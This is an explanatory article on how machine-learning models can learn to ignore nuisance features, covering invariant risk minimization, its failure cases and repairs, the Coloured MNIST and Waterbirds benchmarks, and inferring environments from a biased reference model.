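# Discovering automatically which features a model should ignore

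## What is an invariance, and why should a model have to discover it?

A machine-learning model is invariant to an aspect of its input if changing only that aspect never changes the output. A classifier that sorts photographs by animal should be invariant to the tilt of the camera and to the carpet under a cat, because neither affects which animal is in the photograph. A language model that answers factual questions should give the same answer whatever opinion the user mentions.

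A nuisance feature is an aspect of the input that should not affect the output. Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the task. In a photograph of a gull over the sea, the sea is a nuisance if the task is to name the bird, but it is what the model must recognize if the task is to name the habitat. The photograph alone does not determine which task the model has. Usually a person decides, but a line of research in machine learning tries to get as much of the answer as possible from data.

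Nuisance features do harm when they happen to predict the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then misclassifies a cow standing on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it ties a nuisance feature to the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

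It is hard to say in purely statistical terms what makes such a link spurious. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, applies the term to any pair of a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Both green grass and a cow-shaped outline meet this definition, so it does not distinguish between them. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

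Ordinary training, formally called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model that minimizes the average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. Because this average covers only the training examples, the trained model will use grass if doing so lowers the average, whether or not grass will help it predict future data.

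A second batch of photographs taken under other conditions might reveal the problem. For example, 80% of the cows in one country might stand in green pasture, and 90% of the cows in another. Each batch is an environment, meaning data collected under one set of conditions, within which the correlations are fixed. The change from 80% to 90% suggests that pasture isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. Mixing the two batches without recording where each picture came from removes this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often do this on purpose. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the version most of the field uses, shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

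The same problem appears in the literature under other names, including "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities that use these names mostly cite their own work.

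### Symmetries, and invariances that the data contradict

Camera tilt and green pasture are both nuisance features, but they relate very differently to the training data. The training set contains cats at many angles, all labeled "cat", and the angle carries no information about the label. Tilt is a symmetry already present in the data, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. Pasture, however, does predict "cow", so the training data contradict the invariance we want, and a model that ignores pasture gives up a feature that would have lowered its training loss.

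*Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) adopts a sensible default for symmetries, which is to start with every known symmetry and unlearn only those that the training data contradict. This default fails in the cow example because the data contradict invariance to landscape, so the model would drop the invariance it needs. More photographs with the same bias would only make the link between grass and cows seem more certain. Evidence against the link has to come from a second environment, an assumption or a person.

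Symmetries present a milder difficulty. An invariance constrains the model, and as *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) observes, the least constrained model may well reach the lowest training loss, so ordinary training does not necessarily favor even a harmless invariance. The right amount of invariance can also vary within one dataset. For example, turning a handwritten digit upside down preserves the label of a 0 but not of a 6. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) therefore objects to methods that transform every input over the same range.

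### Coloured MNIST

To study invariances that the data contradict, researchers want a case where they know the strength of every correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues built one from MNIST. They first gave digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1. They then flipped that label at random in 25% of the images, so even perfect digit recognition would predict the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green to match the final label, with an error rate set separately for each environment.

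| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

The test depends on the random flips. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel explain in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021) that the flips make shape a less reliable guide than colour in the training data, where colour is right 85% of the time on average. When they cut the flips to under 10%, shape became the better predictor and ordinary training did well.

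With the flips at 25%, ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training environments but only 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that used only colour would score 10% at test. The best possible model that ignores colour scores 75% in every environment, and the same kind of network, trained on grey versions of the images, came close to that, with 73.0% at test. So the network could learn the shapes, but colour predicted the labels better during training. Ignoring colour lowers training accuracy by about ten points and raises test accuracy by nearly sixty.

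This setup is very artificial. It has a single nuisance feature with two values, and that feature's correlation with the label reverses completely at test time, which few real changes in conditions would cause.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The other standard case uses photographs and a less severe shift. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs labeled by species and pasted them onto either water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

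Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, each combining a label with a nuisance feature. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Creager and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.3% on the worst group, waterbirds on land, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

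Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data when they compute average accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of that data, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy either, because the model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which it had in effect memorized.

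The 60.3% baseline for ordinary training also varies more than its frequent appearance in the literature suggests. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a heavy penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data, while the average never fell below 93%. More recent baselines include 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), 66.4% in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024), and 74.1% in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026). A method that raises the worst group to 78% therefore gains about 18 points over the 60.3% baseline, but only about 4 over Alavi's.

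### Why not just tell the model?

People have long specified what models should ignore, often successfully. One way is to build an invariance into the architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across an image, so it responds similarly to a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right. Another way is to augment the training data with transformations that keep the label, such as rotations, crops or changes of colour. Both methods suit symmetries that someone can write down in advance, but neither offers an obvious way to make a model ignore the habitat.

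Group labels record which nuisance feature each example has. Sagawa and colleagues used these labels to train a model to minimize the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss, a method known as group distributionally robust optimization. Combined with a heavy penalty on large weights, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

Delzer and Bender found that several correction methods depend on group labels, and that manual annotation is often infeasible. Creager and colleagues add that privacy rules may forbid collecting these labels, and that even when there are plenty of records, such as which device took a scan or which department ordered it, it remains unclear which should define the environments. The number of groups also grows quickly, since five yes-or-no attributes and a two-way label already make 64.

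An imprecise list of nuisance features can still help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the nuisance feature is gender. They withheld gender and instead supplied the related attribute "wearing lipstick", along with four distractors such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same weight penalty. However, someone still had to know roughly what the model should ignore to choose an attribute related to gender.

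Often nobody knows in advance which features a model should ignore. Delzer and Bender describe an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays rather than on the lungs. Such features are easy to label once someone has spotted them, but others are more obscure. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained models on knee X-rays that could "predict" whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans. Knees hold no medical information about eating refried beans, so the models must have picked up other patterns in the images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warns that new test data will not always expose such patterns because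 it may contain them too.

Language models can also rely on features they should ignore. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked a language model "Where is Paris located?" and got "France". They got the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. To test this under controlled conditions, they further trained the open OLMo-2 models on facts, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar wording, and 93% when antonyms replaced key words, which should have ruined the question. It completed 40% when the facts were put in a sentence pattern from another subject area. Nonsense like "Quickly sit" succeeded only 13% of the time in that experiment, so the Paris example is extreme and the antonyms are better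 evidence. Few annotators would have thought to list a sequence of parts of speech as a feature to ignore.

Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that human annotations inherit the annotators' biases, while the patterns that mislead a model may be invisible to people and may differ between models. An incomplete list of features to ignore can also make a model worse in some cases. Alavi added a second nuisance feature to Waterbirds, a watermark that usually agreed with the label, and trained a network to ignore only the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on birds where only the watermark disagreed with the label, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the network could no longer use the background to counteract the watermark. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

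Four approaches try to shift some of this work from people to data. Invariant risk minimization takes data already sorted into environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Environment inference starts with pooled examples, with no record of where each came from, and uses an algorithm to sort them into environments. Learned augmentation chooses transformations as part of training. Counterfactual generation produces copies of an input that differ from it in one respect, to find features that should make no difference. Learned augmentation is mainly a tool for symmetries, while the other three look for invariances that the training data contradict.

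## How does invariant risk minimization tell stable features from unstable ones?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains one model on several environments and penalizes it for using features whose relation to the label changes between them.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the idea with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ².
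- X₂ is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y by linear regression in two environments, one where σ² is 10 and one where it is 20. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but its mean squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. A regression on both variables has an error below 1 and puts nearly all its weight on X₂. The weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second.

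Ordinary training therefore relies on X₂. Suppose that in a third environment some fault fixes X₂ at a million, whatever Y is. The predictions of the regression on both variables are then off by more than 900,000, while the regression on X₁ alone works as before. The training error does not reveal this risk. The only sign of it is the small change in the coefficient from 0.909 to 0.952, which IRM uses.

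The stable feature in this example is also the cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this holds more generally. If the environments differ only through interventions that leave the mechanism producing Y unchanged, except for its noise level, then a predictor is invariant across all of them exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y.

### From the ideal objective to IRMv1

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ(*w*∘Φ) is the average loss of the combined model in environment *e*, the objective is:

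minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(*w*∘Φ) over Φ and *w*,
subject to: *w* minimizes Rᵉ(*w*′∘Φ) over all classifiers *w*′, in every training environment *e*.

The first line is ordinary training. The constraint requires *w* to be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. For the usual losses, this means that inputs with the same features must have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. In the cow example, a Φ that keeps the colour of the landscape will generally break this condition, because the link between pasture and cows differs between the two countries. A representation that discards everything can also satisfy the constraint, but its loss is high.

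This problem has two levels, because checking a single Φ means solving a separate optimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier is just the number 1.0, by which the model multiplies that prediction. The penalty measures whether some other multiplier would reduce the loss in any environment:

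minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d Rᵉ(*w*·Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. The gradient penalty falls smoothly to zero as Φ removes X₂, unlike a more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's own best one. Even when Φ shrinks X₂ almost to nothing, each environment's regression can undo the shrinking with a huge coefficient, which keeps that distance from falling smoothly. Fixing *w* at 1 stops training from driving the gradient penalty towards zero by making Φ tiny and *w* correspondingly large, which would not change any prediction.

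### Coloured MNIST by hand

In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both.

Take a predictor that uses only colour. It outputs log-odds of +*a* for the colour that usually goes with label 1 and −*a* for the other. Colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data, so the best value is *a* = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735, which corresponds to a confidence of 85%. In an environment where colour is right with probability *p*, multiplying the output by *w* gives the loss

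R(*w*) = *p* · ln(1 + e^(−*wa*)) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 + e^(*wa*)).

Its derivative at *w* = 1 simplifies to *a* · (0.85 − *p*), the log-odds times the gap between the predictor's confidence and its accuracy. In the first environment this is 1.735 × 0.05 = +0.087. The positive sign means smaller outputs would lower the loss, so the predictor is overconfident there. In the second environment the derivative is 1.735 × (−0.05) = −0.087, so the predictor is underconfident.

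If a predictor uses only shape, its log-odds are ±ln(0.75/0.25) = ±1.099. Its 75% confidence matches its accuracy in both environments, so both derivatives are zero.

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in first environment (nats) | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Loss in second environment (nats) | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| Sum of losses | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| Gradient in first environment | +0.087 | 0 |
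| Gradient in second environment | −0.087 | 0 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 0.0150 | 0 |

Averaged over the two environments, the loss is 0.423 for colour and 0.562 for shape, so ordinary training favours colour. Under IRMv1, the objective is 0.845 + 0.0150λ for the colour predictor and 1.125 for the shape predictor. The shape predictor therefore has the lower objective once λ exceeds 0.279/0.0150, or about 18.6.

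A real network can mix colour and shape, so its threshold will differ. But no colour-only predictor can avoid the penalty by changing its confidence, because that confidence would have to be both 80% and 90%. The only exception is *a* = 0, which ignores colour altogether.

The same formula shows that the penalty depends heavily on how much the environments differ. If colour were right 84% of the time in one and 86% in the other, the gaps would be a fifth as large, the squared gradients a twenty-fifth, and the threshold for λ would rise to about 464. If the two environments were pooled and split at random, colour would be right 85% of the time in both halves, so the penalty would be zero and no value of λ would help.

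In the original experiment, IRMv1 scored 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% at test. The test score was about fifty points above that of ordinary training and six below that of the network trained on grey images. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) reports a similar result for classifying the sentiment of sentences. The nuisance feature was an added final exclamation mark or period that usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it at test. Ordinary training scored 30.7% and IRMv1 scored 62.0%, almost the same as training on sentences without the added punctuation (62.3%).

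In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings behind the 66.9% partly by accuracy on the test environment, but set those for ordinary training arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues reran the task with a squared loss and random settings. IRMv1 still easily beat ordinary training in test loss, but when they selected the model using only the training environments, IRMv1's test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero.

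### What people still have to supply

IRM requires a record of which environment each example came from, but nobody has to identify the nuisance feature, such as colour. The nuisance feature's relation to the label must change between environments, while the useful feature's relation must stay the same.

A careless split into environments can make the method penalize the stable feature instead of the unstable one. Suppose someone put every Coloured MNIST image whose shape agrees with its label into one environment and all the others into a second. Shape would always predict the label correctly in the first and never in the second, so the penalty would fall on shape. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance. The choice of environments therefore supplies much of the information that a list of nuisance features would, but it is often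 easier to obtain because the hospital or camera that produced the data is already known.

The environments also have to overlap. If a feature value occurs in only one of them, there is nothing to compare it with.

### Too few environments

Two environments are enough for Coloured MNIST because it has one nuisance feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses what happens with more nuisance features. In its model, each input mixes some stable features with *d* features whose average values, given the label, differ between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective itself. When the mixing is linear, IRM recovers the stable features if there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, the best solution to the IRM objective uses unstable features and has a lower loss than the predictor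 that uses only stable ones.

With too few environments, invariant risk minimization can mistake unstable features for stable ones. A weighted sum of unstable features looks stable if its best coefficient is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation that the *d* weights must satisfy, and a solution generally exists when there are no more equations than weights. In some cases, a predictor built only from unstable features satisfies the constraint and still outperforms the stable one in training. Arjovsky and colleagues' own linear theorem required even more environments, though they noted that two were often enough in practice. Photographs can vary in far more than one or two ways, and few datasets have hundreds of environments.

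Bae and colleagues showed the effect by adding a second nuisance feature to Coloured MNIST, a small patch in one corner of the image. Colour was right 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, and the patch was right 80% and then 90%. In both environments, colour and patch are both right in 72% of images, both wrong in 2%, and in conflict in 26%. A predictor that adds the two signals is therefore perfectly stable across the environments, and even the ideal two-level objective has no basis for rejecting it. IRMv1 scored 13.4% when both correlations were reversed at test, below the 17.1% for ordinary training on the original task.

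### Unstable predictors that pass the penalty

Rosenfeld and colleagues also constructed a non-linear predictor that defeats IRMv1. It uses only stable features around the typical inputs of each training environment, and all features, stable and unstable, everywhere else. With many unstable features, almost no training example falls outside those regions, so the penalty is tiny. But the inputs of a sufficiently different test environment fall almost entirely outside them. The predictor then behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and its accuracy can fall almost to zero if the correlations reverse. The proof establishes that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize them.

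Their own counterexample is harder to dismiss because it differs only slightly from Coloured MNIST. They reduced each image to two bits, shape and colour, and used labels of +1 and −1 with a squared loss. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The table covers inputs whose shape indicates +1.

| | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees with shape |
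|---|---|---|
| True average label, first environment | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| True average label, second environment | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Output of the stable predictor | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Output of IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.956 | 0.294 |

The IRMv1 solution depends on colour, yet its penalty is zero. In each environment, the gradient is the output times its error, averaged over all inputs. In the first environment, the output is slightly too high when colour and shape agree, which contributes about +0.007, and too low when they disagree, which contributes about −0.007. In the second environment, the contributions are +0.018 and −0.018. The true invariance condition would require the output to be right in each case, but IRMv1 only requires these contributions to cancel.

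When colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time at test, the loss was 0.18 for the stable predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution. So a very strong penalty made the model depend on colour more than it did with no penalty. Adding more environments of the same kind does not help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. All three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers here, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference. With a neural network trained on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, whereas the theory predicts that it would do worse.

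A third weakness concerns environments that are too similar. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that the squared gradient in each environment can be at most 2*L*δ, where δ bounds the total training loss and *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change. So when the training loss is small, the penalty is also small, whichever features the model uses. This matters most for large networks, because the penalty has almost no effect on a network that fits every training image almost perfectly, as the one on Waterbirds did.

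They tested this on a ten-variable version of the X₁ and X₂ example, in which a number *e* sets the noise in each environment. They kept *e* at 0.2 in one environment and set it to 2, then 1, then 0.6 in the other. The unstable variables should all have zero weight, but IRMv1's error in those weights rose from 0.205 to 0.464 to 0.686. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty approached zero late in training, but test accuracy stayed below that of their modified methods.

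Small samples also cause trouble, because even a stable feature will show slightly different correlations in two finite samples. A strict constraint can therefore rule out every useful predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the correlations in three two-bit environments by half a percentage point or less, the strict form of IRMv1 produced a model that always outputs zero. Bae and colleagues halved the number of images in each Coloured MNIST environment to 12,500, and IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 66.9% to 58.5%.

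### Repairs

Yoshida and Slavakis deal with similar environments by exaggerating their differences. They square the gradient for each example before averaging, which lets them combine the penalties of several environments with weights that may be negative. The result stands in for the penalty in environments more extreme than any in the data. One version cut the error on the unstable weights from 0.464 to 0.206 in the middle setting, but only from 0.686 to 0.564 when the environments were most alike. Another version worked better with large image networks, raising accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%.

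Bae and colleagues return to the two-level problem. Their method, meta-IRM, takes a trial training step on one environment and measures the updated model's loss on another. It then adjusts the original parameters so that a step on one environment also helps on the other. Meta-IRM scored 70.4% on Coloured MNIST, and 68.3% with half the data. Accuracy dropped to 13.6% when they used the same environment for the trial step and the measurement, so the method depends on comparing different environments. With the added corner patch, meta-IRM reached 54.5%, which is far better than 13.4% but not much better than chance.

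*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the problem as a game between environments and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no environment can gain by changing only its own part of the model. Its accuracy was similar to or better than the original method's and varied much less between runs. Another variant, V-REx, penalizes differences in the loss between environments instead of using the gradient. In the worked example, colour has losses of 0.509 and 0.336 while shape has 0.562 in both environments, so this penalty also favours shape. In tests by Bae and colleagues, V-REx reached 68.6% accuracy on Coloured MNIST but only 13.5% on their two-feature test, which IRMv1 also failed.

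*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a method, MRI, that reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires examples with the same features to have the same average label across environments, while MRI requires examples with the same label to have the same average output. The simplified version of MRI's condition compares environments directly, so errors within one environment cannot cancel as they do under IRMv1. MRI relies on a stronger assumption, that labels and stable features are equally common in every environment, which would fail if one hospital had a larger share of sick patients.

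Their experiments also suggest that some of IRMv1's poor reputation comes from the way people optimize it. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 scored 23% on the Coloured MNIST test set and often collapsed towards a model that outputs zero. With the augmented Lagrangian, a better method for constrained optimization, it scored 66%, about the same as MRI's 65%, though MRI had the lower test loss (0.64 against 0.69).

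*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a different diagnosis, that adding a penalty to the training loss may make the model worse at its task in both familiar and unfamiliar environments. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that ordinary training could not improve further. That protects accuracy, but on Coloured MNIST it would seem to exclude the shape predictor, which the penalty is meant to favour, because the shape predictor has a higher training loss than the colour predictor.

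### Comparisons with ordinary training

The best-known test of these methods is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the IRM paper. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training. They held out one environment at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

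Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were mainly concerned with how researchers choose settings such as λ. On Coloured MNIST, choosing by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would favour the model that uses colour, since it scores 87% there against 71% for IRMv1. Choosing by test accuracy avoids this, but it uses information that nobody would have in practice. They argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. When they treated all the algorithms alike, carefully implemented ordinary training achieved state-of-the-art results, and no invariant method consistently beat it. This was partly because they gave it a larger network and standard augmentations, which many earlier comparisons had not done.

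*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives figures for five of the datasets, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Average | 63.3 | 61.6 |

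IRM is slightly ahead on two datasets and behind on three, and most of its deficit in the average comes from DomainNet alone.

These datasets mostly test a different problem from the one IRM addresses. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but a dog is labeled "dog" in all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had already written, in the dialogue that closes their paper, that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is usually stable and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding.

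The 2025 comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis fits this explanation. On Coloured MNIST, ordinary training scored 30.9% and IRMv1 scored 64.7%. On a similar dataset of coloured clothing images, they scored 28.4% and 74.3%. But averaged over PACS and VLCS, ordinary training scored 67.2% and IRMv1 67.0%, and none of the eight other IRM variants in the comparison did better than ordinary training.

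## Can the environments be inferred from the data?

Environment inference tries to split pooled data into the environments that invariant risk minimization needs. The algorithm has to find the examples that break the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, without being told that the background is the nuisance feature. Most methods find them using a reference model, which is trained first and usually relies on the nuisance feature.

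### What the mistakes of a biased model reveal

A model that classifies birds by background will be right about waterbirds on water and wrong about waterbirds on land. Its mistakes therefore identify the conflicting examples, in which the nuisance feature disagrees with the label, even without background labels.

This works only if the reference model relies more on the nuisance feature than on the useful one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied when that happens, using a version of Coloured MNIST. They trained a network to identify the digit in images where 99% of the digits appeared in their assigned colour. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, its accuracy was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they instead trained a network to identify the colour, its accuracy was 99.97%, so the correlation with the digit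 did no harm. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and the correlation hurts only when the nuisance feature is the easier one to learn.

Mistakes are most informative early in training. When the correlation was harmful, the loss on images where colour matched the digit quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the conflicting images first rose and began to fall only later. A large network eventually memorizes the conflicting examples too, and then it makes no mistakes on the training data.

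How cleanly the mistakes isolate the conflicting examples depends on how biased the reference model is. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a formula for this. Suppose the nuisance feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the data, and the model's prediction follows the nuisance feature except in a share ε of cases. The share of conflicting examples among the mistakes is then

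(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

A more biased reference model is better for inferring environments because conflicting examples make up more of its mistakes. On Waterbirds, where ρ is 0.95, these examples are 5% of the data but about 72% of the mistakes if ε is 0.02. Their share of the mistakes drops to 17% if ε is 0.2, and at 0.5 the mistakes are no more informative than a random sample.

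### Choosing environments that maximize the penalty

Creager and colleagues built their method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by running invariant risk minimization partly in reverse. IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a low penalty. EIIL first takes a model as given and looks for the environments in which its penalty is highest. It has three steps:

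1. Train a reference model on the pooled data with ordinary training, then freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty of the frozen model as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

In the second step, the loss in environment *e* becomes a weighted sum over all *N* examples, (1/*N*) Σ *qᵢ*(*e*) ℓ(Φ(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *qᵢ*(*e*) is the probability that example *i* belongs to *e*. The algorithm can adjust these probabilities by following the gradient, which it could not do if each example had to belong entirely to one environment or the other.

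The best split is the one that most violates the invariance condition. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, such as colour in Coloured MNIST, this split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other.

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First given environment | 80% | 75% |
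| Second given environment | 90% | 75% |
| Inferred: colour agrees | 100% | 75% |
| Inferred: colour disagrees | 0% | 75% |

Shape stays at 75% because the errors in colour are independent of the errors in shape. Colour is always right in one inferred environment and always wrong in the other. The colour-only predictor from the previous section's worked example has a gradient of 1.735 × (0.85 − *p*) in an environment where colour is right with probability *p*. Its gradients in the inferred environments are therefore −0.26 and +1.47, and their squares sum to 2.24. In the given environments the squares summed to 0.015, about 150 times less.

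This split is so sharp that the penalty is hardly needed. IRM weights the losses of both environments equally, although the second contains only 15% of the images. With equal weights, colour predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, so it carries no information about the label. Any method that balances the two environments will therefore rely on shape, which is why several later methods drop the penalty and reweight the examples instead.

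EIIL scored 68.4% on the Coloured MNIST test set, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the given environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. The two higher scores are each uncertain by more than two points, so the inferred environments were at least as good as the given ones but not clearly better.

The result depends on the reference model having learned colour. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels, which is 25% in the standard version. Above 20%, EIIL did as well as IRM or better. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but still beat ordinary training. Below 10%, EIIL failed. Ordinary training learns shape at these noise levels, so the reference model's mistakes are the images whose shape disagrees with the label. EIIL then separates the images by whether shape agrees with the label, and the new model learns to ignore shape. When the researchers used a hand-coded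 colour predictor as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level. So the later steps work, but someone has to judge whether ordinary training has learned the wrong feature. The same problem affects newer methods on some variants of Coloured MNIST.

### Training for the worst group

IRM is one way to use the inferred environments. On more realistic data, researchers have mostly used the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Its objective is

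minimize over θ: max over *g* of (1/*n_g*) Σ ℓ(*f_θ*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the *n_g* training examples in group *g*. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. When it processes an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and takes a training step in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses thus come to count for more. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

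This scheme fails when a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and weighting the groups makes no difference. On the celebrity portraits, with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by heavily penalizing large network weights or stopping training early. They also added a term *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size, since a model tends to do worse on new examples from a small group than its training loss suggests. On Waterbirds, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

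Newer methods that use known groups have reached a similar level. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that compares the average internal features of each group and discourages the classifier from using the directions in which the same kind of bird differs between backgrounds. This method scored 91.2%. About 91% is therefore a reasonable target for methods that have to infer the groups, though this benchmark is unsteady, since the same paper lists group DRO at only 78.6%.

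Creager and colleagues fed the environments from EIIL into group DRO and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO with human group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, so the inferred environments achieved about three quarters of the gain from human labels. The environments worked better when the researchers stopped training the reference model early. They suspect this is because networks first learn easy features such as background colour.

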